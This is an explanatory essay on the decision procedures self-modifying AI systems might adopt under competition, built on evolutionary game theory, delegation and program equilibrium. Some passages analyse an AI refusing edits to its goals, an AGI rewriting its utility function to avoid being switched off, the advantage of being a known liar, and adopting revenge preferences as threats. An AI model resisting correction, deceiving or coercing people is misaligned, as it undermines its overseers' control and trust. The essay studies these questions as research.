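# Which decision procedures self-modifying AI systems would adopt under competitive pressure

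## What does it mean for an AI system to choose how it decides?

A decision procedure is whatever turns an agent's information into action. It includes the agent's preferences (what it tries to bring about), its learning algorithm (how experience changes its behaviour) and its decision theory (how it works out what would follow from each option). Economists and biologists have mostly studied agents that do not choose these things, such as people with given tastes or wasps with given instincts. An AI system's decision procedure is software, so the system, its owner or a process of competition can replace it. The new procedure may treat other agents quite differently, for example by being more generous or by refusing more firmly to yield.

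Since the 1970s, economists have studied which human preferences would become common if the successful ones multiplied, and much of the theory that bears on the same question about AI agents' decision procedures comes from them. In their models, success means material payoff, which is whatever determines whether an agent spreads, such as money, computing power, market share or the number of copies running. An agent may want something other than its own material payoff. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) organises the literature around the question of when evolution produces agents who care only about their own material payoff and when it produces agents who care about something else.

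### Four ways a procedure can change

The most direct way for a system to choose how it decides is to edit itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving that the change raises its expected utility. Working systems edit themselves without such a proof. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a program that went from solving 17% of a random sample of real software problems to 53% by editing its own code base.

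Instead of modifying itself, a system may design a successor that acts in its place and may have a different architecture or goals. In both cases, the system chooses how a later agent will decide. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats modifying oneself and building a successor as one ability.

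Often an AI system's owner makes this choice. For example, a firm picks the AI agent that will negotiate for it, or retrains the one it has. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews earlier work on such delegation and concludes that delegating seems to act as a commitment, because the owner cannot change course mid-game in response to others. In one simulated population whose members could delegate or act for themselves, choosing a ready-made agent did best in the long run. The paper also reports that delegation may make people more selfish and more willing to cheat.

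Finally, several variants can compete while some process copies the most successful one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents and grows it into a branching tree of descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) borrows the vocabulary of genetics as well as the method, calling an agent's source code its genotype and its test results its phenotype. In practice, these routes are combined. Each variant in the Darwin Gödel Machine arises by self-editing and is then scored on benchmarks. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that these scores take the place of proof in Schmidhuber's design.

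These coding agents solve their problems alone, so each agent's payoff depends only on its own actions. Alger and Weibull observe that in this setting, no agent that behaves differently can outdo one whose only goal is its own material payoff, provided that this agent perceives its situation without error. What an agent should want is less obvious when payoffs depend on what other agents do.

### Two games

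Game theorists write such situations as tables of payoffs. The base game is the interaction that produces the material payoffs, as opposed to any earlier choice of a decision procedure. Two base games that differ in a single number are enough to show most of the problem.

| What the two agents do | Prisoner's dilemma | Hawk-dove |
|---|---|---|
| Both act mildly (cooperate; dove) | 2 each | 2 each |
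| One acts aggressively (defects; hawk), the other mildly | 4 for the aggressor, 0 for the other | 4 for the aggressor, 0 for the other |
| Both act aggressively | 1 each | −1 each |

An agent's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is always the best reply, because it gets 4 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best reply to the rest. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium here, although both agents would get twice as much if both cooperated.

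Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds, each managed by an AI and each with $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar for the climate at 2 units, and each values a dollar for cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both pay for their own streets, each fund gets 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, because each also benefits from the other's gift. But a fund that pays for its streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000, so neither has a reason to give.

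Hawk-dove describes a dispute over something both agents want. A hawk refuses to yield, and two hawks damage each other. The best reply to a hawk is therefore dove (0 beats −1), while the best reply to a dove is hawk (4 beats 2). This gives two equilibria in which one agent plays hawk and the other dove, and a third in which both choose at random. If the other agent plays hawk with probability h, hawk earns 4(1 − h) − h and dove earns 2(1 − h), which are equal when h is 2/3. Each agent then earns 2/3 on average, a third of what two doves earn. In both games, the efficient outcome is 2 each, the best that both agents can get by acting alike. Agents who choose their actions separately for their own material gain have trouble reaching it.

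### Which types last

Nash equilibrium concerns agents who choose. Biologists needed a counterpart for agents who merely inherit a way of acting, and John Maynard Smith and George Price supplied it in 1973. Take a very large population in which everyone is of one type, the resident x, and agents meet in random pairs. A few agents of another type, the mutant y, enter and make up a small share ε of the population. Write w(x, y) for the material payoff to an agent of type x who meets one of type y. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, counts x as evolutionarily stable against y if

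ε·w(x, y) + (1 − ε)·w(x, x) > ε·w(y, y) + (1 − ε)·w(y, x), for every small enough ε.

The left side is the residents' mean payoff and the right side is the mutants'. A type is evolutionarily stable if it meets this condition against every possible mutant. When mutants are rare, both types meet mostly residents, so their payoffs against residents matter most. Their payoffs against mutants matter only if they do equally well against residents.

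In the prisoner's dilemma, resident defectors earn 1 + 3ε and cooperating mutants earn 2ε, so defection is stable. When cooperators are the residents, they earn 2 − 2ε while defecting mutants earn 4 − 3ε, so the cooperators' share of the population shrinks.

In the hawk-dove game, neither pure type is stable. Hawks can invade a population of doves because a rare hawk earns close to 4 while the doves earn about 2, and doves can invade a population of hawks because a rare dove earns about 0 while the hawks earn about −1. The stable type plays hawk two-thirds of the time. Every mutant earns 2/3 against this type, the same as the type earns against itself, so stability depends on which of them does better against the mutant. The stable type earns −2/3 against a hawk, compared with −1 for another hawk, and 10/3 against a dove, compared with 2 for another dove.

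### Selecting actions or selecting preferences

So far the types have been ways of acting, with each agent's move built in. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls this the direct approach. In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed an alternative, later called the indirect approach, in which agents inherit preferences, act on them as well as they can, and multiply or die out according to the resulting material payoff. They applied it to a simple two-player game in which the players knew each other's preferences, and found that a preference for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable.

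The calculation has two steps. The first finds an equilibrium in terms of what the agents want. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma has a conscience that subtracts 3 from the value it places on exploiting a cooperator. It now values that outcome at 4 − 3 = 1, which is less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation, so two such agents can settle on cooperating. The second step counts only material payoffs and ignores the conscience. The two agents score 2 each, whereas one that exploited the other would have scored 4. Whether agents with a conscience do better than the rest of a population then depends on whom they meet and on what each can tell about the other.

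Actions produce payoffs, but Alger argues that there is a reason for nature to select preferences instead. Human life contains so many kinds of interaction that nature would have had to supply an automatic response for each one, whereas a preference can guide choice in all of them. The same argument seems to apply to a general-purpose AI agent that meets new situations daily. It is less clear that such an agent has preferences in the required sense. Clifton warns that systems trained by evolutionary methods may run on a messy collection of rules of thumb that no utility function captures well. It may be safer to describe these systems with the direct approach, treating the whole collection as the type.

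### Choice and selection in one meta-game

In the stability condition, x and y can be complete decision procedures, not just actions or preferences. Then w(x, y) is the payoff to procedure x when it plays the base game against procedure y. This creates a meta-game, in which the moves are procedures. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe one version, the program game, in which two people each submit a computer program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Even if it is hard to say how one program should reason about another, the two people face an ordinary game, so standard tools such as Nash equilibrium apply.

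Deliberate designers and blind selection can thus work on the same table of payoffs. A designer who wants material payoff looks for a best reply to the other procedures in use. Selection removes a resident procedure when a mutant is a strictly better reply to it. An evolutionarily stable procedure is therefore always one that designers could settle on in equilibrium, though not every equilibrium between designers is evolutionarily stable.

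*From Teleology to Evolution*, by Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt, compares choosing a conscience with inheriting one by solving the same game both ways. A first player can take a sure payoff or trust a second player, who then either rewards or exploits that trust. A second player with a strong enough conscience rewards it, and first players can pay for an imperfect signal of whether their partner has one. In one version, players decide before the game whether to have a conscience. In the other, they inherit their conscience or lack of one, and the share of trustworthy players grows whenever they earn more than untrustworthy ones.

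When players chose deliberately, one equilibrium had no trustworthy players. If the signal was cheap enough and some further conditions held, there were also equilibria with a mix of trustworthy and untrustworthy players. Selection led to the same two kinds of population, depending on the starting point. But when the habit of buying the signal evolved too, the population could circle around the mix without settling. Berninghaus and colleagues insist that the two explanations are not interchangeable, even though their results are similar, because rational choice responds to expected consequences and selection responds to past ones.

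An earlier comparison seems to show a sharper disagreement. In *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation*, Dufwenberg and Güth (1997) studied two firms that sell the same good. In the evolutionary version, each seller can come to value sales for their own sake, and its rival can see this. With the cost parameter set to 1, each seller supplies 3/11 of the amount that would saturate the market, compared with 1/4 for plain profit-maximisers, and the price is 5/11 instead of 1/2. In the delegation version, owners hire agents and design their pay, and each firm supplies 1/4, as plain profit-maximisers would.

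The cause appears to be the contracts more than foresight. In this model, a hired agent receives a fee per unit sold and bears the production costs, so it ignores what the rival firm does, and neither owner can influence the other's agent. If owners could instil the same taste for sales that evolution acted on, they would face the same payoff table as the mutants, and their equilibrium would also be 3/11. A later version of the study, *Indirect evolution vs. strategic delegation*, examines when the two approaches lead to similar outcomes.

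Two differences remain even when the table is the same. The first is whose goals count. A system that edits itself or builds a successor judges the result by its present goals, and an owner judges it by the owner's goals. Selection operates regardless of anyone's goals. Suppose a system gives its partner's payoff twice the weight of its own. When both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, each earns 2, and the system values the outcome at 2 + 2·2 = 6. If it were edited to defect, it would earn 4 and its partner nothing, an outcome it now values at only 4. It will refuse the edit, even though the edit would double its material payoff. Under selection, the variant that accepts the edit will multiply faster.

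However, an agent can sometimes protect its goals by changing its utility function. Clifton discusses surrogate goals, where an agent under threat adopts an extra goal that it does not really value, so that blackmailers target that goal instead of what the agent cares about.

The other difference is that designers can look ahead. In the stag hunt, a hunter can catch a hare alone for a payoff of 1, or go for a stag, which yields 3 if the partner does the same and nothing otherwise. Two designers who can confer may switch to stag together. In an evolving population of hare hunters, mutants that hunt stag earn 3ε on average when their share of the population is ε, so they die out unless they already make up more than a third of it. Foresight can also lead to conflict, since two designers who each expect the other to back down can both build a hawk, a system that fights rather than yields.

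### How the question entered AI research

Clifton's 2020 agenda is concerned with failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, meaning destructive conflict, coercion, and long-lasting social dilemmas, like the prisoner's dilemma, that keep destroying value. It identifies three abilities that machine intelligence may change: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or creating successors, and modelling other agents. Researchers developed the existing theory of cooperation by studying humans, who are poor at all three, and the agenda calls for new tools that build on that theory.

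Commitment means binding oneself in advance to an action that may not be a best reply when the time comes. In one of Clifton's examples, a target that gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. A threatener that simply does what is best after a refusal will drop the threat, since 0 is better than −2, and a target that knows this has no reason to give in. But if the threatener has rewritten itself to carry out the threat regardless, and the target can tell, the target does better by giving in. Self-modification lets an agent make such a commitment, but the commitment affects the other side's choice only if that side can model the agent, for instance by inspecting its source code.

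It is unclear whether AI systems will be easier to read than people. Clifton suggests that agents trained together may have partial access to one another's internal workings, which humans never had during their evolution. But they lack the signals of intention that humans evolved, such as visible anger.

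## Why could an agent gain by wanting something other than its own success?

How others treat an agent depends on what they expect it to do, which depends on what they believe it wants. If they can see that it wants something other than its own material payoff, they may treat it better, and this can be worth more than the payoff it gives up by acting on that desire. In the hawk-dove game, two agents who care only about material payoff earn 2/3 each on average. If one of them comes to enjoy fighting so much that it always plays hawk, an opponent who knows this does best to play dove, and the fighter earns 4.

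In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how a party can gain by binding itself, because its opponent then has to take the bound behaviour as given. Contracts and burnt bridges bind people from outside, and the economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that emotions can bind them from within. In the title of his article, he asked whether Homo economicus, the self-interested agent of economic theory, would choose a utility function with a conscience if he could choose one. (A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent wants it.) Someone who would feel too guilty to cheat makes a good partner in ventures where cheating can't be detected, so people with a recognisable conscience get offers that others do not.

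For this to work, a conscience has to be hard to fake. Frank pointed to involuntary signs, such as blushing after a lie. As *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) explains his argument, a mutant who could control these reactions would deceive others more easily but would also react more slowly to predators and enemies. For an AI system, source code that others can read may be the closest equivalent to these signs.

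### A game that breeds altruism or spite

Two agents each choose how much effort to put into some activity. If agent i chooses a_i and the other agent chooses a_j, agent i's material payoff is

a_i(k·a_j + m − a_i).

Here m is the return on the first bit of effort by an agent acting alone, and the term −a_i makes further effort less rewarding. The number k describes how the agents affect each other. If k is positive, each one's effort makes the other's more productive, as when two companies develop products that people use together. If k is negative, the agents get in each other's way, as when two companies sell the same product. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1994) used a game of this form to compare selfish and altruistic agents. In 2000, Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended the analysis to spiteful agents, who will give up material payoff to lower another's.

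Each agent maximises its own material payoff plus α times the other's. An agent with a positive α is altruistic, one with a negative α is spiteful and one with α = 0 is selfish. The agents know each other's α before they act.

The calculation follows the two steps of the indirect approach, starting with the agents' choices. Agent i's choice is best by its own lights when a small change in a_i no longer raises the sum it maximises, which happens at

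a_i = [m + k(1 + α_i)·a_j]/2.

The same formula holds for agent j with the labels exchanged. With m = 1 and k = 0.5, two selfish agents each choose 2/3 and earn 0.444.

The second step counts only material payoffs and looks for the α that no mutant can improve on. Suppose a mutant's α differs slightly from everyone else's, so that its own action changes by da_i and its partner's by da_j. Its material payoff changes by

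(k·a_j + m − 2a_i)·da_i + k·a_i·da_j.

According to the formula for a_i, the expression in brackets equals −α_i·k·a_j. If both agents start with the same α and the same action a, the total change is therefore k·a·(da_j − α·da_i). At a stable value this must be zero, so α must equal da_j/da_i, which is how much the partner changes its action for each unit by which the mutant changes its own. In other words, the stable weight on the partner's payoff equals the partner's responsiveness. From the formula for a_j, that responsiveness is k(1 + α)/2, so

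α = k(1 + α)/2, and hence α = k/(2 − k).

Alger and Weibull at one point give the stable value as k/2. This is the weight on the partner's payoff when the two weights add up to 1, so the weight on the agent's own payoff is 1 − k/2. Dividing the partner's weight by the agent's gives k/(2 − k) again.

The stable α is 1/3 for k = 0.5 and −0.2 for k = −0.5. With m = 1, the material payoffs are as follows.

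| The two agents | k = 0.5, where "other-regarding" means α = 1/3 | k = −0.5, where "other-regarding" means α = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 0.4444 each | 0.1600 each |
| One other-regarding, one selfish | 0.4463 for the altruist, 0.4649 for the selfish agent | 0.1607 for the spiteful agent, 0.1558 for the selfish one |
| Both other-regarding | 0.4688 each | 0.1563 each |

When k = 0.5, an altruist that meets a selfish agent works harder than a selfish agent would. If its partner did not react, this extra effort would lower the altruist's payoff from 0.4444 to 0.4414. But the extra effort makes the partner's effort more productive, so the partner also works harder, which raises the altruist's payoff to 0.4463. The selfish partner gains even more, but selfish agents still earn less than altruists on average. While altruists are rare, selfish agents mostly meet one another and earn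 only 0.4444, compared with the altruists' 0.4463. A selfish mutant earns 0.4649 once altruism is common, which is less than the 0.4688 that altruists earn together.

Alger and Weibull stress that altruists do not spread here by helping one another, because a rare altruist almost never meets another. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* notes that researchers have turned to this mechanism to explain altruism that kinship and reciprocity do not explain well.

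Altruism stops growing before agents reach the efficient outcome. Two agents who gave each other's payoffs full weight (α = 1) would earn 0.5 each, the most they can get by acting alike. But in a population of such agents, a mutant with α = 1/3 would earn 0.52, because its partners work hard for its benefit and it does less for theirs.

When k = −0.5, a spiteful agent puts in more effort than a selfish one would, because its effort harms the partner. The partner's best reply is to put in less, which leaves more for the spiteful agent. The right-hand column of the table is a prisoner's dilemma in which the moves are preferences. Two spiteful agents earn less than two selfish ones, though the loss is small here, about 2%. Selection will not undo this loss, because a spiteful agent earns more than a selfish one would in its place, whatever the partner's type.

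*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) finds that when all members of a group care about one another to the same degree, more altruism never lowers the group's payoff as long as the equilibrium is stable. Selection can still push a population towards spite, because each mutant's success depends on its own payoff rather than the group's.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists call actions strategic complements if an agent's best reply to more of the other's action is to do more itself, and strategic substitutes if its best reply is to do less. In the example, k determines which case applies and also whether an agent's effort helps or harms its partner. In other games, complements can harm the partner and substitutes can help it, and then the agent's response matters rather than the harm or help.

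Heifetz and colleagues' rule is that altruism can benefit an agent when the players' actions are complements, and spite can benefit it when they are substitutes. An altruist shifts its action in whichever direction helps its partner. With complements, the partner shifts the same way, which helps the altruist in return. This holds even when the action is harmful, as when two states are building up arms and each state's weapons prompt the other to build more. An altruistic state builds fewer weapons, its rival follows, and the altruist gains. With substitutes, the partner shifts the opposite way, so altruism makes the partner's response worse for the agent and spite makes it better.

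Alger and Weibull apply this to human prehistory. Hunting big game takes teamwork, so one hunter's effort makes another's more worthwhile. When food is scarce, one gatherer's effort can make another's less worthwhile, since people have to walk further to find berries if others have already picked the nearest ones. Alger and Weibull suggest that natural selection could therefore sustain more altruism among hunters than among gatherers.

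A population will not necessarily reach a stable value, but Heifetz and colleagues prove that it does in this game for any nonzero k between −0.4 and 0.5. If the population starts with every value of α between −1 and 1, any selection process that favours higher material payoff ends with everyone at k/(2 − k). The two cases in the table lie just outside this range of k, but their values are still evolutionarily stable.

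### How general the advantage is

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that the worked example is not a special case. In its model, agents maximise their material payoff plus an extra term, which can have positive, negative or zero strength and could stand for altruism, concern for status or almost anything else. In almost every game of the kind the paper studies, and for almost every such term, an agent gains from having some non-zero strength of it when the other agent has none. If types with higher payoffs grow faster, a population therefore does not settle on pure payoff-maximisers.

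As in the example, a disposition affects an agent's payoff directly, through its own actions, and indirectly, through the actions of others. If payoffs vary smoothly, an agent that is already maximising its material payoff loses almost no payoff by changing its action slightly, so the direct effect of a very weak disposition is negligible. The indirect effect usually is not, because it is proportional to the change in the other agent's action. A weak disposition of one sign, positive or negative, will then bring a net gain.

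The result does not show which disposition will win, or whether a population with it will be better off. It depends on choices that vary continuously, such as how much to produce or invest. In the two-move prisoner's dilemma, a conscience too weak to stop an agent from defecting gives others no reason to treat that agent differently. The main result also assumes that agents see each other's preferences perfectly.

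Mistaken beliefs can serve as commitments too. Heifetz and colleagues use the same effort game to study agents who want only material payoff but misjudge m, the basic return on their own effort. With m = 1, the population converges on overestimating m by about 9% when k = 0.5 and about 5% when k = −0.5. An overconfident agent works harder than an accurate one would. Its partner responds with more effort when k is positive and less when k is negative, and the agent gains in both cases. The bias shrinks if agents spend part of their time on tasks where nobody else affects the result. If half of all tasks are of this kind, the 9% falls to about 4.5%. An AI agent that mostly solves problems alone would therefore be under less pressure to overestimate the return on its effort than one that mostly competes or collaborates.

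### Managers who do not maximise profit

Firms can commit themselves similarly by choosing what to reward their managers for. Alger and Weibull compare the evolution of preferences with a 1987 model by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd. In the model, two owners each write a contract that pays a manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. The managers learn each other's contracts before deciding how much to produce.

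Suppose the price is 40 minus the total quantity produced, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both contracts reward only profit, each firm makes 10 units, the price is 20 and each firm earns 100. Now suppose one owner instead rewards the manager with a weight of 0.4 on profit and 0.6 on revenue. Costs reduce profit but not revenue, so the manager acts as if each unit cost only 4 to make, and produces 14. The rival's best reply is to cut back to 8. The first firm earns 112 and its rival 64.

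The rival's owner can earn more than 64 by writing the same contract. Each firm then makes 12 units and earns 72, and neither owner can gain by changing the weights. As with spite, each firm has a reason to adopt a goal that leaves both worse off when both adopt it. Customers benefit, since the price falls from 20 to 16. If the firms instead competed by setting prices, and each raised its price when the other did, the rule for complements suggests that owners would want managers who compete less aggressively, and customers would lose.

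Alger and Weibull note that the advantage of such contracts seems to depend on the managers knowing each other's terms, because a contract can influence the rival's output only if the rival's manager takes account of it. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their general result also covers this kind of delegation, so in almost any interaction with smooth choices, an owner can gain by hiring someone whose preferences differ from the owner's.

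These findings complicate Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that firms which do not behave roughly as profit-maximisers are unlikely to stay in business for long. Alger and Weibull conclude that the managers of successful firms may be aiming at something other than profit. In the example, a manager who cares only about profit earns the firm 64 when competing with a revenue-seeking rival, which earns 112.

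### Would an AI system edit its own goals?

A common argument in AI safety holds that an advanced AI system would protect its final goals, the things it values for their own sake. A system that wants paperclips will normally judge an edit towards thumbtacks to be a mistake, because it judges the edit by its present goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that dealings with other agents can reverse this judgement. They expect an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad, human-like abilities, to edit its utility function only if the edit would advance its present goals. This will usually require that the AGI cares how other agents treat it and that they can at least partly observe what it wants.

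Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can gain by changing its goal because others may respond to the goal itself and not only to the agent's actions. This is their reply to the objection that a paperclip-maximiser could keep its goal and adopt whatever behaviour would produce more paperclips. In their extreme case, a villain with a scanner that reads utility functions will destroy everything the agent values unless the agent changes what it wants.

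In a more ordinary case, the AGI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Suppose the AGI values good treatment at 5 and loses 2 by giving the reward. Once Alice has treated it well, it has no reason to reward her, so she expects nothing and treats it badly. But if it visibly edits itself so that breaking a promise would feel like a loss of 3, it will reward her, and Alice can rely on this. By its original goals, it ends up with 5 − 2 = 3 instead of nothing.

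Threats work similarly. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested that an AI might add a preference for costly revenge to its utility function and reveal it to deter attackers. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that would find receiving less than $80 of a shared $100 unbearable. A partner who gets nothing without a deal will probably accept $20, but if both agents have this preference, they can't agree on a split and both get nothing.

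The edit does not always benefit the agent, even when everyone can see it. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that the castle is strong stays away, one who knows that it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. An AGI that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so an attacker can infer weakness from its silence, and it loses the castle half the time. If it loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, its average loss is 5. A known liar would lose only 2, because attackers could not trust its claims and would always raid the fields.

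In the effort game, whether an agent gains from editing itself depends on whether its partners notice the edit. A selfish agent that adopts α = 1/3 among selfish partners earns 0.4463 if they notice and 0.4414 if they do not, compared with 0.4444 for staying selfish. If partners who fail to notice treat it as selfish, it gains on average only when they notice more than about 63% of the time. A smaller edit, to α = 0.1, loses much less when it goes unnoticed, as expected from the hill argument, so the agent gains on average as long as partners notice more than about 19% of the time.

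Others must also believe that the change will last, and an agent that can edit itself again will find it harder to convince them. Miller and colleagues note that an AGI that breaks a promise can later rewrite itself to regain trust, so it has less to lose by cheating, and others have less reason to trust its record. Once an AGI can visibly edit itself to be honest, declining to do so will look suspicious. Potential partners will also worry about fake edits and hidden ways of reversing real ones.

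The more of its original goal an agent gives up in an edit, the more it must gain in return. In the story that opens their paper, a paperclip-maximiser edits its goal to give equal weight to paperclips, its programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. If it divides its resources according to these weights, only a third goes to paperclips, so the edit is worthwhile only if it more than triples the resources the AGI can expect to have. This is plausible in the story because the programmers would otherwise switch it off. An agent that already dominates its surroundings would have little reason to make such an edit.

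A series of edits can also end badly even if each looks good when the agent makes it. Suppose a paperclip-maximiser and a thumbtack-maximiser form an alliance, and each edits itself to value both products equally. A powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new goals, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip-maximiser has turned against the only thing it originally wanted. It could have prevented this by adding a rule that any later edit must also be an improvement by its original goals. But the thumbtack-maximiser would have had less reason to trust the first edit, because a later one could more easily undo it.

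### Would rivals come to want the same things?

Miller and colleagues then consider many AGIs competing for scarce resources, where a small disadvantage is fatal. They assume that the AGIs all have the same technology and do not coordinate to limit competition. Let p be the share of an AGI's utility function that serves to influence others, for example by making it a trustworthy ally. If a higher p always brings more resources, each AGI has to match its rivals or die, and p rises towards 1. To survive, the agents sacrifice almost everything they originally cared about. If a single utility function is best for gaining resources in this way, the survivors will converge on it, whatever they started with.

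Such convergence would contradict the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. It would be compatible with a weaker form, that each such pairing can exist in some environment. Miller and colleagues present convergence only as a possibility.

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that more p is always better, and the effort game suggests that this need not be true. With k = 0.5, giving weight to a partner's payoff helps up to a point, but in a population at the stable value of α = 1/3, a mutant with α = 1 earns 0.45 while the residents earn 0.4688. The best preference also depends on the game. If some AGIs mostly meet situations where k is positive and others mostly meet situations where it is negative, selection pushes their preferences in opposite directions. Miller and colleagues allow for this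 by suggesting that agents in different environments might share one master utility function that specifies what to want in each, though an agent might store only the part it needs.

Even in a single environment, the best preference can depend on which preferences other agents have adopted. Miller and colleagues describe aggressive and passive AGIs in what is essentially the hawk-dove game. Neither type can take over completely, so the population keeps both.

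The original goals might also survive in part. An AGI that started out wanting paperclips may have made only edits that would lead to more paperclips, in which case the weight it gives them would probably shrink without reaching zero. The AGIs would all keep more of their original goals if they could agree on a ceiling for p. Each would be tempted to break the agreement, but cheating would be harder to hide because an edit benefits an AGI only if someone can see it. Miller and colleagues think this makes the agreement more stable, although an AGI could still cheat by making an edit that only one neighbour can observe.

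## If agents can see how others decide, does cooperation win?

Altruism spread among agents in the effort game, who could see one another's preferences, but selection did not reach the efficient outcome. Those agents had to give every partner's payoff the same weight. Agents that recognise their own kind can instead cooperate with one another and treat others as others treat them. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, showed that a few such mutants can overturn a population in which everyone does badly.

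### The secret handshake

Robson's mutants carry a signal that doesn't lower their payoff, and they check whether each partner carries it too. A mutant treats residents, who lack the signal, exactly as they treat each other, but it plays for a better outcome with other mutants. Robson calls this the secret handshake.

Suppose the residents always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so that they earn 1 whomever they meet. The mutants defect against residents and cooperate with each other. If their share of the population is ε, they earn on average

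(1 − ε)·1 + ε·2 = 1 + ε.

They are ahead of the residents however rare they are. (Alger and Weibull print the average as 2 − ε, which attaches the two weights to the wrong payoffs.)

The handshake also helps in the stag hunt. Mutants who hunt hare with residents and stag with each other earn 1 + 2ε, while residents earn 1, so they can spread however rare they are at first. Mutants who always hunt stag can spread only if they start out common enough. Once the handshake mutants have taken over, nobody gains by switching back to hunting hare, so the better outcome lasts.

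Cooperation does not last in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the whole population consists of handshakers, who cooperate with anyone who gives the signal, each earns 2, and a new mutant that gives the signal and then defects earns 4. Robson concluded that agents who play once with each partner can cooperate temporarily but not permanently. If they play repeatedly, his argument seems to make cooperation eventually inevitable.

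*Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* studies these imitators in a model where signaling can reduce the sender's payoff. Once imitators have displaced the handshakers, everyone defects, so agents that don't send a payoff-reducing signal do better. The population then returns to its original state, and a new handshake can invade. The journal version shows that cooperation still occurs for a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare.

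Imitators succeed because they can signal that they will cooperate without being disposed to cooperate. If agents could see each other's preferences directly, an exploiter could not pass as a cooperator.

### When every preference is possible and visible

Alger and Weibull describe a mutant that values mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at 7 instead of 2 and otherwise cares about its material payoff. It still prefers to defect against a defector, since 1 beats 0, but it prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, since 7 beats 4. Two such mutants can therefore cooperate with each other while defecting against selfish residents, as handshakers do, but with no signal apart from the preference itself. They could also settle on a worse equilibrium in which each cooperates a quarter of the time, but they would still earn an average of 23/16 from each other, more than the 1 from mutual defection.

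In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved that when such mutants can arise, only efficient outcomes can be stable. Their theorem covers symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions, played by agents who meet at random from a very large population and see each other's preferences perfectly. Mutants may have any preferences over the outcomes of the base game. They call a population stable if all its types earn the same and a small group of mutants can neither earn more than the residents nor change the residents' behaviour much.

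The proof uses the handshake. Suppose residents earn v from one another but would earn a higher payoff, v*, if they all switched to another action, the efficient one. One possible mutant is indifferent between all outcomes, so every action is a best reply for it. It can therefore copy residents when it meets them and play the efficient action with other mutants. If mutants are a share ε of the population, they earn (1 − ε)v + εv* on average, which is more than v.

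The theorem does not cover the effort game, where agents choose from a continuous range, but the same mutants would undermine altruism there. When k = 0.5, altruists with α = 1/3 earn 0.4688 each. Mutants who matched the altruists' effort, but worked harder with one another, would earn 0.0313ε more. Spite is vulnerable too, because when k = −0.5, spiteful agents earn 0.1563 each, while agents who all held back could earn 0.1667.

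An efficient outcome can still be unstable if residents respond poorly to mutants who would exploit them. A population of unconditional cooperators is efficient, but a defector among them earns 4. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that an efficient outcome is stable if the efficient action is also the only best reply to itself, as hunting stag is. Alger and Weibull report that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can also be stable. Residents would sustain it if they were content to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate, but strictly preferred to defect if there were any chance that the partner would defect. A mutant could then get at most 2 from a resident by cooperating and at most 1 by doing anything else.

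In some games no preferences can protect the efficient outcome. Suppose two agents meet at a narrow bridge. If one crosses while the other waits, the one who crosses gets 4 and the one who waits gets 2. If both cross or both wait, they get nothing. The best they can do by acting alike is to each toss a coin, which gives them 1.5 each on average. But a resident agent is willing to toss a coin only if it is indifferent between crossing and waiting. When it meets a mutant that also tosses a coin, it is just as willing to wait every time. The mutant then earns 2 on average instead of 1.5, and the resident's preferences don't rule this out.

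### Programs that cooperate with their copies

AI agents could reveal their decision procedures by showing their source code. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. A Nash equilibrium of this game is called a program equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) suggests that program games could also describe smart contracts, or language models that act on prompts written by different people.

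In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If two people both submit this program, each gets a payoff of 2. If one of them submits a different program, the other's program defects and the person who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

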